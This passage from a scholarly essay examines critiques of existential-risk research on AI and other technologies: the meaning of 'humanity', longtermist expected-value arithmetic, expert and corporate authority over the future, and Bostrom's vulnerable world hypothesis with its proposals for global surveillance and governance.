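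Schuster and Woods also cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who points out that Indigenous peoples have already endured the ecological collapse, forced relocation and cultural disintegration that many others fear from climate change. Bostrom, by contrast, considers humanity as a whole, and in 2013 he captioned a graph of world population with the remark that the Spanish flu, two world wars and the Holocaust "scarcely register" on it. Schuster and Woods argue that this view turns "humanity" into what the philosopher Theodor Adorno called jargon, a word that lets people present self-interest as service to mankind while hunger and plenty remain unchanged.

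Bostrom's remark is callous. It is true of the species but wrong as a statement about people. Arendt's work suggests another meaning of humanity, missing from the standard definitions: many different peoples sharing the earth. Genocide attacks humanity in this sense, and no population graph can show the damage. A separate word for extinction still seems useful, because a genocide may leave survivors to testify and courts to try the killers, whereas extinction leaves nobody to do either.

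The evidence for neglect is mixed. Bostrom complained that an academic database contained 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in March 2020 and found 2,103 on dung beetles, 100 on human extinction and 7,166 on genocide. They accuse researchers on existential risk of ignoring the large literature on genocide, and may well be right, but their figures do not refute Bostrom's complaint.

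The objection from inequality also relies on an idea of humanity. Critics who say that some people are far more exposed to danger than others, or that Bostrom's scale discounts their dead, imply that these people have the same claim to protection as anyone else. That claim must come from their being human, in the sense of living persons who count equally, since the victims live in many countries and it can hardly come from citizenship. Adorno took such equality for granted when he complained that the jargon "caricatures the equal rights of everything which bears a human face".

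The critics can reasonably reply that one can believe everyone has equal rights without believing that anyone may speak for everyone. The first belief treats humanity as a standard to which any person can appeal, while the second treats it as an agent with representatives. But Schuster and Woods also want humanity to act together, provided that this starts from particular people who depend on one another. In a later chapter, *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, they ask for collective decisions and consent "at a planetary level", and suggest that the result might be "a kind of planetary government". They disagree with Bostrom about how humanity should come to act, since they want new forms of democracy and think he relies on technocrats.

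### One agent or many people?

Hecker's Cambridge dissertation reads existential risk research alongside three earlier German thinkers. The oldest, Martin Heidegger, thought that modern technology was above all a way of seeing things as stock for use. Nature comes to look like a huge filling station, and people may eventually regard themselves as stock too. Hecker argues that existential risk research sees the future in this way, as a problem of optimisation, and so tries to save humanity by a logic that "cannot make sense of this concept". But Heidegger regarded even concern for the survival of the species as a symptom of the will to mastery, so on his view any attempt to prevent extinction would make matters worse. Hecker calls this an impasse and turns to Heidegger's students Arendt and Günther Anders, who wanted people to survive.

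In *The Human Condition* (1958), Arendt treated plurality, the fact that many people live on the earth and no two are the same, as the basis of politics. She used "action" to mean beginning something new among other people, whose responses nobody can foresee. Workers who walk out over canteen food and end up bringing down a government have acted in this sense, while a bricklayer following a plan has not. Humanity in Arendt's sense cannot have a strategy as a general can, because its members keep beginning new things.

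Hecker uses this idea against Bostrom's hope for "technological maturity", a state in which economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. Arendt thought that modern science had begun to "act into nature" by setting off processes, such as those in a nuclear bomb, that would never have occurred without people. The unpredictability of human affairs then spreads to the physical world. On this account, a civilisation with the greatest possible control over nature would have very little control over its future. This is too strong as a general rule, since smallpox vaccination gave people more control over nature and made their future safer. The argument is more convincing for technologies that start processes nobody knows how to stop, as some people fear advanced AI will.

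Arendt wrote that only the total abolition of action could hope to cope with unpredictability, and Hecker finds a struggle of this kind already under way, at least in theory. The philosopher Phil Torres argues that as destructive technology becomes cheap and widely available, researchers should study the people who might want to use it. If each of *N* people could destroy the world, and each had the same independent probability *p* of doing so within a century, the chance that at least one of them would do it is

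1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If a million people could each destroy the world, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. With ten million people it is over 99.99%. On this reasoning, humanity is both the victim in need of protection and a crowd of suspects. The remedies that Hecker collects from the literature include global surveillance and the use of drugs or genetic changes to improve people's morals. (Hecker also cites the astronomer Martin Rees on identifying likely criminals in advance, but Rees was predicting pressure for such measures, not asking for them.) The arithmetic is correct, but the case for watching everybody depends on a forecast that technology will enable one person to destroy the world.

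Anders thought that people feared extinction far too little. In the 1950s he wrote that the old truth that all humans are mortal was out of date, because the bomb had made it possible to kill humanity as a whole. He thought people were failing to learn this because they can make things whose effects they can't imagine. A man can picture ten deaths and grieve for them, but he can't picture a billion, even if he works in the factory that makes them possible. Anders called his contemporaries "inverted Utopians", since ordinary utopians imagine things they cannot produce. He would not have been surprised by an AI researcher who tells a reporter that his work might end the human race and returns to it the next morning.

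Anders writes that "we" have become the lords of the apocalypse, but most people in the 1950s could neither build a bomb nor stop one. Calling them part of this "we" implies that they shared in a decision that a few governments made. Hecker also corrects Anders, pointing out that asteroids and supervolcanoes could always have ended the human race, so the belief in humanity's permanence that the bomb destroyed had never been true. Technology could therefore help humanity survive as well as threaten it, and researchers on existential risk can fairly say that Anders saw only part of the problem.

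### Governing the species

Michel Foucault studied how governments came to manage people as a species. In lectures and a book from 1976, he contrasted the old right of kings to kill or to spare with a newer kind of power, which he called biopolitics. It manages populations rather than individuals, through birth rates, vaccination and sanitation. Its object is what he called "man-as-species", a phrase that *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* quotes. Foucault did not deny that such power saves lives, but he thought that a government responsible for the life of a population would also look for people who endangered that population, and that modern states had killed on an enormous scale in the name of survival.

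Davidson (2022), in *Extinctiopolitics*, compares existential risk studies with this older form of government. He uses the title word for the politics of Bostrom and Ord, which aims to optimise the future life of humanity by predicting and preventing whatever might annihilate it. A health ministry can check its forecasts against last year's deaths, but nobody can calculate a rate from past human extinctions, so estimates of extinction risk depend much more on the judgement of whoever makes them. Extinction is also easily confused with existential catastrophe. Davidson attributes to the field a one-in-six chance that humanity will go extinct in the next century, whereas Ord's one in six covers existential catastrophes of every kind.

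Davidson borrows Freud's idea of a screen memory, a memory that hides a more painful one. He argues that the image of the species dying evokes present disasters, especially the climate crisis, but obscures capitalism's part in them. This is an interesting suggestion about why the image appeals to people, but it is difficult to test, because a critic could find a screen in an author's work whether the author mentions the climate constantly or never.

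History provides firmer support for Foucault's worry. *Elites Against Extinction* (Harper 2021) describes British eugenicists between the wars who feared for the future of humanity and blamed other humans. In 1928 the physician Charles John Bond compared the poor to cancer cells and told his audience that "we ought to welcome the extinction of the degenerate race". In 1936 the biologist Julian Huxley warned that humanity would gradually destroy itself unless it widely adopted eugenics. Both men spoke on behalf of humanity while treating some people as a threat to it.

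Harper does not claim that today's researchers want the same thing. He calls their aims laudable and thinks it a stretch to find the ingredients of genocide in Bostrom's philosophy, as Torres has done. The main connection he draws is that some writers on existential risk share the eugenicists' wish to improve human beings. A person can want to prevent an engineered virus from killing everyone without having that wish.

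### From expansion to protection

The history of the wish for better humans helps to explain how "potential" entered the definition of existential risk. Transhumanists want to use technology to increase human capacities radically. Bell and Taillandier trace their political ideas to Britain in the 1920s, where the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane and the crystallographer J. D. Bernal hoped that science and socialism together would remake the species and send it into space. By the end of the Cold War, the movement's centre had moved to the United States and its politics had become liberal. The "extropians", who gathered around a magazine founded in 1988, were libertarians. Their leading thinker, Max More, rejected every natural, moral or religious limit on self-transformation and looked forward to new species branching off from *Homo sapiens*. Humanity needed no representative in this scheme, because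 each person would choose their own path.

Bostrom came out of the same circle, but in 2002 he argued that states should cooperate to prevent existential risks. He argued that markets would not do it, since there is little profit in preventing a catastrophe, and that people cannot learn by trial and error from their own extinction. He later described a "singleton", a single decision-making body at the highest level, which might be an AI system and could solve global coordination problems. Bell and Taillandier see this as a narrowing of political ambition. Earlier transhumanists had wanted to abolish capitalism or the state, whereas Bostrom would keep both and make them safe enough for posthumans to emerge.

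*From Boundless Expansion to Existential Threat* traces the same shift from utopian visions to warnings of catastrophe, in which preserving intelligence and civilisation becomes a goal. Ideas about who or what would bring about the posthuman future also varied. *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales* (Taillandier, 2021) identifies three liberal ones: the free individual who remakes himself, the market, and the rational adding-up of everyone's interests over the long term. Humanity can appear as a single subject in the third, but only as a sum of interests, which leaves out the arguing among people that Arendt thought politics was for.

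Observers disagree about why the change happened. Gleiberman, in a working paper from the University of Antwerp, calls it a strategy in which the same people kept advocating the same technologies but replaced their old optimism with talk of safety. But at least one transhumanist saw a real departure, complaining in an essay published by the IEET, an institute Bostrom co-founded, that his idea of existential risk was "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". Bostrom's 2002 paper suggests a simpler explanation than either. He already counted the failure to become posthuman as a catastrophe, so for him protecting humanity included protecting its chance to expand.

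Bell and Taillandier object that transhumanists let a scientific or economic elite choose humanity's goals, and Harper objects that the wish to improve the species has an ugly past. Both objections count against the idea of lost potential. Someone who fears only that an AI system will kill everyone can fully accept both objections and be just as afraid.

Schmitt's warning applies even if the aim is only to prevent extinction. A government could expel an enemy from humanity for that purpose, and would probably find more support than if it were pursuing a posthuman future. Arendt's point about plurality and Foucault's about populations also apply, since a plan to keep people alive can treat them as a single agent or as a mass of suspects. So does the complaint about genocide, because no genocide has caused human extinction.

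The line between extinction and lost potential is harder to draw for AI than for a virus or an asteroid. Bell and Taillandier report that Bostrom and his colleagues saw a special obligation to create descendants with the highest moral capacity, whether biological posthumans or machines. Someone who holds this view could sign the same warning about extinction as someone who is afraid for her children. If such machines later replaced people, the two signatories might disagree about whether the extinction they had warned about had happened.

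## The view that experts and companies gain authority over the future

If governments act on warnings of extinction, someone has to choose which future to protect and how much people alive today should give up for it. Critics of existential framing argue that the warnings themselves help experts and companies gain this authority. A calculation can make one policy look compulsory, so whoever does the calculation seems to have settled the matter. Experts who state a probability of doom gain standing from it, and companies that build dangerous systems can present themselves as the only people able to contain them.

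### A hundred times a million lives

The best-known version of the longtermists' sum comes from Bostrom's 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each of whom lives for a century. That makes

10^9 × (10^9 ÷ 10^2) = 10^16 lives.

Now suppose that some measure lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point. A percentage point is 10^−2 and a millionth is 10^−6, so the reduction is 10^−8, or one chance in a hundred million. The expected value of the measure is the value at stake multiplied by this change in probability:

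10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives.

This is a hundred million lives. On this reasoning, a health ministry that could either fund the measure or save a million people from malaria should fund the measure.

The multiplication is correct, and governments make similar calculations when deciding whether a dangerous bend needs a crash barrier. But a roads department has accident records, and drivers who dislike its decision can vote against the council. In Bostrom's example, the measure has only a one in a hundred million chance of preventing catastrophe. Otherwise the million people die of malaria and nobody benefits, and the calculation doesn't account for whether they agreed to this.

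Longtermist reasoning also ignores who gains and who loses. Kessler (2024), in *Longtermism, Big Tech, and the Rebalancing of Historical Time*, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who wrote in 2013 that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal. He reasoned that people in rich countries are more productive and innovative, so saving them has larger later effects. Beckstead was writing about indirect effects, not anyone's intrinsic worth, but that distinction might not matter to a sick person whom a ministry passed over for this reason.

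Somebody also has to choose the numbers. If the measure lowers the risk by 10^−11 instead of 10^−8, its expected value falls to 100,000 lives, less than that of the malaria programme. No experiment could distinguish between these two reductions, so in practice whoever chooses the figure makes the decision.

*Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021) reports a larger version of Bostrom's sum. In it, he allows a 1% chance that 10^54 people will come to exist, and he values reducing the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point at a hundred billion times a billion lives, or 10^20. The figures as reported multiply out to 10^32, a trillion times more. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, because either number outweighs anything a government could do for people now alive.

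Philosophers call a related problem Pascal's mugging. A man who claims to be a wizard offers you a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for your wallet. He is almost certainly lying, but the prize is so large that, if you go by expected value, you should hand it over. Cremer and Kemp suggest that researchers set a threshold of plausibility and spend little effort on dangers below it. They report that colleagues usually avoid the problem by replying that the danger from advanced AI this century is not tiny. This is a good answer if the estimate is sound, but it makes the argument depend on the people who make the estimate.

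### The people who supply the probabilities

Epistemic authority is the standing to be believed about something that others cannot easily check. A patient who accepts a doctor's word about a tumour recognises this kind of authority, but the doctor still needs the patient's consent to operate. Critics fear that experts on extinction will gain a right to decide simply because people believe them about the danger.

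Published estimates vary widely. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six, while Bostrom has put the chance above one in four. Martin Rees gives even odds of a slightly different event, collapse or extinction by 2100. We can test a weather forecaster's probabilities against her record, but no such record can exist for human extinction. Cremer and Kemp doubt whether Ord's methods justify the scientific credibility that the public gives his estimate because it is a number. They also consider the survey of machine learning researchers that his AI figure draws on to be weak evidence on this question. Ord himself calls the case for existential risk from AI "clearly speculative".

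These estimates have nevertheless helped the researchers who made them get official attention. By 2021, a report by the UN Secretary-General had referred to existential risks and Boris Johnson, then British prime minister, had mentioned Ord. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, was passing researchers' advice to the government. It repeated Ord's recommendation to fund research into safe advanced AI. Cremer and Kemp complain that Ord chose this over delaying or stopping the technology. A one-in-six chance of catastrophe does not by itself favour research over a ban. That choice also depends on what one hopes to get from AI and whether one thinks a ban would work, and an expert on probabilities has no special authority on those questions.

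Still, experts do not lose influence by refusing to give numbers. An adviser who tells a minister that a danger is "serious" is also guessing, and that guess is harder to challenge than a number because "serious" is vague.

### Criticism from inside the field

*Democratising Risk* is the fullest statement of this complaint. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp both studied human extinction professionally when they wrote it, Cremer at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Kemp at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. They call it "commendable and overdue" that the subject is receiving academic attention, and they want researchers to study it better.

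Cremer and Kemp criticize what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, so they count creating more happy people as a gain. Cremer and Kemp describe the approach as an ideal type because particular writers may accept only parts of it.

Cremer and Kemp then object to the definitions of existential risk. Bostrom at least states his values openly, since he ties humanity's potential to technological maturity. Ord's "longterm potential" sounds more neutral, but he doesn't define "potential". Another definition, the loss of "a large fraction of expected value", doesn't specify how large the fraction must be. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, but somebody who cares most about freedom or equality might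 not. Ord would postpone the question of what our potential is until humanity is safe. Cremer and Kemp reply that nobody can identify threats to a potential without first knowing what it is.

Under this approach, dangerous technologies might destroy humanity, but never developing them would also count as a catastrophe. Its supporters therefore recommend developing protective technologies before hazardous ones, instead of stopping development. Cremer and Kemp ask how anyone could know the right order decades in advance, and why this should be easier than a ban. They point out that military research into changing the weather seems to have largely ended after a 1976 treaty. They also note that researchers on existential risk are more willing to stop dangerous experiments with viruses than to stop work on AI, and they suspect that this is because AI is central to the future these researchers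 want. A simpler explanation is that AI is harder to ban because it has far more customers than dangerous virus experiments do.

Cremer and Kemp believe few people share the outlook behind the approach. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers identified as consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. When the World Transhumanist Association surveyed its members in 2007, 90% of the 760 who replied were men. The field's main centres are in Oxford, Cambridge and the San Francisco Bay Area, and much of its money comes from a few very rich people. By December 2021, Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, had given $196 million to work on potential risks from AI and over $14 million to the institute where Cremer worked. Cremer and Kemp accept that none of this proves the outlook wrong, but they object to relying on it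 alone when its supporters want to influence policy for everyone.

They also fear that governments will react to the prospect of extinction with a "stomp reflex", seizing emergency powers to reassert their control. Their main example is the American president's power to launch a nuclear war alone. They warn that a remedy can add to the danger, and want researchers to include this "response risk" when assessing a threat.

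Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study how global catastrophes happen, and how one might kill everybody, without settling whether extinction would be bad or which futures are best. Philosophers can work on those questions separately. Cremer and Kemp also want everyone to state their assumptions and to learn from climate science and disaster research, where analysts ask who is exposed to a hazard and why they are vulnerable to it. They would recruit people with more varied backgrounds and beliefs. Above all, they would put policy recommendations before deliberative assemblies and wait for a wider group of ordinary citizens to approve them.

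Cremer and Kemp argue that diverse groups make better judgements, and that voters are unlikely to tolerate catastrophes that would kill many of them. They think it almost inconceivable that ordinary citizens would sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of an intergalactic future. This is surely right, and it is the best argument for their proposal. But their main example of what they fear, the president's power over nuclear weapons, arose in a democracy. Elections alone don't prevent such power from developing, so the proposal's success would depend heavily on whether governments had to follow the assemblies' advice.

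### The weight of the future

Cremer and Kemp object to the values and methods of the techno-utopian approach. Kessler, a media scholar at the London School of Economics, thinks the problem starts with how longtermists see history. He compares their view with two others. The first is the belief in progress, which treated the past as evidence of steady improvement and the present as one stage of it. The second is what the historian François Hartog calls "presentism", in which people lose confidence in progress, expect catastrophe and see the past and future only as extensions of the present.

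Longtermists fit neither description, because they regard neither improvement nor disaster as inevitable. They place nearly all value in the future, and they consider the present enormously important because this generation may secure or lose that future. They give the people now alive little weight compared with the vast numbers who might follow, and they give the past the least weight of all.

Kessler argues that this makes a person's importance depend on how much she will affect the far future, "as judged by those who claim to calculate the future most accurately". An AI researcher in California might then count as more important than a nurse in Lagos, and the researcher's own colleagues would be the ones judging.

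Kessler turns to Walter Benjamin for a way to resist this. Benjamin, a German critic, wrote his *Theses on the Philosophy of History* in 1940 while trying to escape the Nazis. On Kessler's reading, he thought that the idea of progress discarded people and memories that did not fit its direction, and wanted historians to recover these fragments and confront the present with them. Kessler suggests starting with the Codrington plantation in Barbados, where the labour of enslaved people helped to enrich All Souls College in Oxford. Its history would remind people that the money and prestige needed to make plans for humanity are concentrated in certain places for reasons, some of them violent.

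Kessler goes too far when he writes that longtermists reduce the value of the living. They usually hold that everyone counts equally and that future people outnumber the living. A surgeon who saves ten patients instead of one doesn't think the one was worth less. But anybody can count the surgeon's patients, whereas the number of future people is only someone's estimate, so Kessler's question about who judges is still a good one.

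### Visions that recruit people

Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and technology, uses the term "sociotechnical imaginaries" for the visions of the future that guide a society's decisions about technology. She defines them as "collectively held, institutionally stabilized, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which people believe science and technology can help bring about. For example, the vision of every family owning a car came true partly because planners who shared it acted as if it would. They built motorways and out-of-town shops and closed railway lines, until a family without a car had trouble buying food.

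Although almost nobody desires extinction, those who warn of it do have a desirable future in mind, in which somebody has prevented it. To find out whom they have in mind, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025), in *The Stories We Govern By*, compared texts by three prominent voices in the debate. These were the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity; Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants AI to develop as fast as possible; and the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm that technology does to marginalised people.

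| Text | Expected or hoped-for future | Society today | Science and technology | Who should act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI, *The Problem* (2025) | AI disempowers or kills everyone unless people intervene | Laboratories fail to take the danger seriously | AI takes over research and outruns human understanding | Governments together, with a global "off switch" |
| Andreessen, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) | Growth and abundance without limit | Builders create progress and regulators obstruct it | They can solve every material problem | Entrepreneurs in free markets |
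| DAIR, *Research Philosophy* (2022) | Technology serves marginalised communities | Elites steer research to their own advantage | They are never neutral, and some things are best left unbuilt | Communities, from the bottom up |

Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts are deterministic, because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. This is an unusual use of the word. A doctor who tells a patient that an untreated infection will kill him isn't a fatalist, since she wants him to take the medicine. More usefully, they find that each text allows for only one kind of remedy and one kind of person to apply it. MIRI's remedy would give power to governments and international bodies rather than to AI companies, which MIRI accuses of failing to deal with the problem. Oldenburg and Papyshev think that this remedy implicitly favours technocrats.

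A single text cannot represent a whole movement, and Oldenburg and Papyshev acknowledge that they did not trace how such visions reach policymakers. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) examined 31 texts on AI, most from the year after ChatGPT appeared. They classed thirteen as the work of enthusiasts, ten as the work of "catastrophists" and five as critical of both camps. The other three presented several views.

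Garibay-Petersen and colleagues treat "artificial intelligence" as a mobilising concept, a term they take from the German historian Reinhart Koselleck. People who use such a concept claim to describe where history is going while rallying others to bring that future about. "Communism" worked like this in 1848, when people had great expectations of it but almost no experience of it. Similarly, much of what people say about AI concerns systems that nobody has yet built.

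According to Garibay-Petersen and colleagues, such talk gives experts and companies power by creating urgency. Enthusiasts and catastrophists both say that AI is advancing at unprecedented speed. If the advance is unprecedented, past experience is no guide, and predictions don't have to fit it. If it is also fast, people must act at once, and elections and public debate take too long. The obvious people to act are then those who already understand the technology, which in practice means the companies and sympathetic officials. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave citizens no part in this when he told the US Congress in 2023 that "government and industry together can manage the risks".

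Garibay-Petersen and colleagues picked prominent texts and did not measure their effect on readers. Their doubts about the technical soundness of the forecasts rely heavily on tests of GPT-4 and other models of its time, which provide little evidence about later systems. They also note that critics of extinction talk say it is time to act. An appeal to urgency can even create time for democratic decisions. The signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted laboratories to stop for six months, and a legislature struggling to keep up with events should welcome such a delay.

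### The builders as guardians

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan argues that AI executives have very successfully defended the awkward idea that the people who create a danger are the best people to guard against it. O'Sullivan, who teaches digital humanities at University College Cork, says these executives have made themselves "humanity's reluctant guardians". In his account, warning of extinction makes them appear indispensable. They then argue that somebody less careful will build the machine if they don't, which gives them a reason to go faster and demand more money. They also claim a special responsibility that makes outside control look like interference.

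O'Sullivan adds that such leaders make the machine seem inevitable. Since the middle of the twentieth century, researchers have promised human-level AI within a couple of decades. He thinks this interval is convenient because it is short enough to attract investment and long enough to delay accountability. He interprets executives' claim that nobody can stop progress as a claim that nobody can stop the executives themselves.

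O'Sullivan's main example is the OpenAI crisis of November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, which had invested billions in the company, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. Altman soon returned, and the board members who had opposed him resigned. O'Sullivan concludes that the company cared more about profit than about saving humanity. But the episode also counts against part of his argument. The board had the formal authority to restrain the company but lost because it lacked the support of the staff and the money, and Altman did not need to warn of extinction to defeat it.

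Gleiberman regards the turn from techno-optimism to safety as a strategy, and calls effective altruism a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers. She argues that its leaders attract people with charities for the very poor and then lead them towards the far future and AI. She says warnings protect a technology by "inoculation", in which advocates admit a limited fault in their project so that outsiders have less to accuse them of. Someone who has already said that AI might kill everyone is hard to dismiss as naive, and also gets to define what making it safe means.

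Gleiberman supports this claim with grant records. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, and OpenAI later set off a race to build larger models. Such grants show that money given for safety can speed up AI development, which is a serious charge, but they do not show that the donors intended this.

Gleiberman also borrows the philosopher Alfred Nordmann's account of "speculative ethics". A writer moves from an "if", such as a machine that might one day escape control, to a "then", such as a research programme that governments should pay for now, and readers stop asking how likely the "if" was. This does happen, but it can also be prudent to prepare for something unlikely, as people do when they insure their houses against fire.

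### Interest and truth

The guardianship argument fits executives much better than it fits many of the other people who warn about AI. Many of them have no stake in an AI company, and some want their own field to stop. In 2002 MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, asked for donations to help create superintelligent AI and described them as the best investment a charitable donor could make. It now wants governments to be able to switch off the development of such systems everywhere. Gleiberman wrote in 2023 that effective altruists consider a halt wrong-headed, but this does not describe MIRI, whose history is central to her account. Her case about MIRI's aims is stronger, since Nate Soares of MIRI wrote in 2018 that never building such a machine would be a tragedy comparable to being wiped out by one. People can want to stop a technology for now and still hope to have it eventually.

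Financial interests can also be indirect. According to Kessler, Anthropic got much of its early funding from Moskovitz, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn and the cryptocurrency trader Sam Bankman-Fried. All three also funded work on existential risk. A researcher who owns no shares may still depend on a donor who does. This is a reason to disclose the sources of grants, but it doesn't show that donors dictate what researchers conclude.

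Showing that a warning is convenient for the person who gives it does not refute it, so critics still have to examine his reasons. But when the public cannot check those reasons and has to rely on his word, his interests affect how far people should trust him. It helps to ask what he would lose if everyone heeded the warning. If everyone heeded MIRI, the companies would have to stop trying to build superintelligence. The signatories of the 2023 statement asked only that reducing the risk of extinction be a priority, which required the executives among them to give up very little.

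### How a shift in authority would show

Most of the evidence so far shows influence. When a prime minister mentions a philosopher, or people linked to effective altruism join a British government taskforce on AI, as O'Sullivan reports, it shows that they have access to government, as farmers' unions do. Showing that the right to decide had shifted would require a different kind of evidence.

The clearest sign that experts and companies had gained authority would be a law that let them make a decision that used to belong to a legislature, a regulator or a court. For example, a company's own safety report might settle whether it could release a new system. It would also count if officials routinely took a probability or a safety limit from certain experts without checking it, and changed it whenever those experts did. Open disagreements would be especially informative, because they would show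 whether ministers still felt free to refuse. To find out whether talk of extinction had caused the shift, researchers would also need to compare AI with other industries. If social media companies won as much freedom without warning that their products might kill everyone, the warnings would explain little of what AI companies have won.

The American record only partly supports the critics. President Biden's 2023 order required developers of the most powerful models to share technical information with the government, which gave officials some power over the companies. In 2025, as Oldenburg and Papyshev describe, a new administration issued an order that treated regulation as a potential obstacle to American leadership. If experts on extinction had gained authority over American policy by 2023, they lost much of it after one election. The companies gained more freedom, but the government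 justified this by the need to win a race rather than to save humanity.

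## The dispute over a world authority

A national rule on AI applies only within that country, and a newly elected government can repeal it. Anyone who thinks one uncontrolled system could kill people everywhere may therefore want a world authority. Nick Bostrom set out the most careful argument for such an authority in 2019, in a paper that is mostly about other technologies. The investor Peter Thiel answers that people should fear a world authority at least as much as the catastrophes it is meant to prevent.

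### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones do moderate harm or are mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back once we have drawn it. Nobody has drawn a black one so far, which he attributes to luck rather than care.

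His main example is nuclear weapons. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction in 1933. By luck, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. He asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded many colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would have spread the secret. A government could have closed every physics department, but the expelled students would have tried to guess the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but probably only after some cities had been destroyed.

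Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its present state, which he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns, and the world has no dependable way to make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation well short of extinction, at the death of 15% of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade.

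If the hypothesis is true, there are four ways to avoid the danger. The first is to stop technological development, but halting all invention would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's standards, so he recommends only slowing the most dangerous lines of research. The second is to change people's motives. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk from easily made weapons by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows whether a new weapon would take a thousand such people to devastate the world or just one.

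That leaves preventive policing, which would deal with the man who has the glass and the battery, and global governance, which would deal with states that have their own reasons to do harm. States would have such reasons, for example, if whichever side struck first in a nuclear war could expect to survive it. Some dangers would require both policing and governance. If one person with a virus could kill billions, a country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger everybody, however well it governed them otherwise.

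Bostrom argues that governments should not wait until a black ball appears, because a blogger might turn a laboratory's published result into a recipe for mass murder within days, whereas a surveillance system would take years to build. He adds that both superpowers recognized the danger of nuclear war for decades but achieved only limited disarmament. This is the strongest part of his case because it gives governments a reason to act before anyone has invented the dangerous technology.

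He also describes how the policing might work. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones. Software classifies what the wearer is doing and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of world GDP.

### Thought experiment or advice?

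The officers in that passage work in "patriot monitoring stations", and names like this suggest that Bostrom did not write it as a blueprint. He calls it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He says very little about the dangers of surveillance and world government because they are already well known. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments.

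Yet in a box headed "Policy Implications" at the start of the paper, Bostrom writes that a general capacity to deal with weapons anyone can make would require "a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". In some scenarios, this system would have to be in place before the weapon was invented. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reads him as arguing for enlarged state capacity. The economist Robin Hanson, in a reply written before the journal version appeared, also took the argument to be about what to build. According to a summary of Hanson (2018) in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, he doubted that technology was making the world more vulnerable in this way and warned against relying too much on governance.

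Both readings have support in the text. Bostrom presents one consideration and leaves the rest to others, but he also advises, in hedged terms, that people with influence over policing or global governance consider that fundamental change may be the only general protection. He says the strength of this reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true, but he does not give a probability.

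His more modest suggestions do not require a panopticon. For example, governments could check the backgrounds of staff in certain biology laboratories, and a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody would need their own machine.

A political theorist would object most to Bostrom's remark that the hypothesis calls for a capacity to stabilise the world, and not necessarily for fully legitimate means of doing so. In theory, one superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in an emergency would suffice. So the argument is about how much power the task would take, and gives no reason why anyone in particular should have the right to use that power.

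### Eight hundred people

Bostrom shares Phil Torres's worry that among enough people with the means to do great harm, somebody will do it. Some assumed figures show how demanding this makes the policing. Suppose that one person in ten million would misuse a dangerous tool, which is 800 people in a world of eight billion, and that the police stop each of them with a probability of 0.999. The chance that at least one succeeds is

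1 − 0.999^800 ≈ 0.55, or about 55%.

The result changes a great deal with the inputs:

| People who would misuse the tool | Chance of stopping each one | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.999 | 8% |
| 800 | 0.9999 | 8% |
| 800 | 0.999 | 55% |
| 8,000 | 0.999 | Over 99.9% |

The last row is closest to Bostrom's view, since he finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the undeterrable residual. If the residual contained 800 people, the police could miss no more than about one attempt in 80,000 to keep the chance of even one success below 1%.

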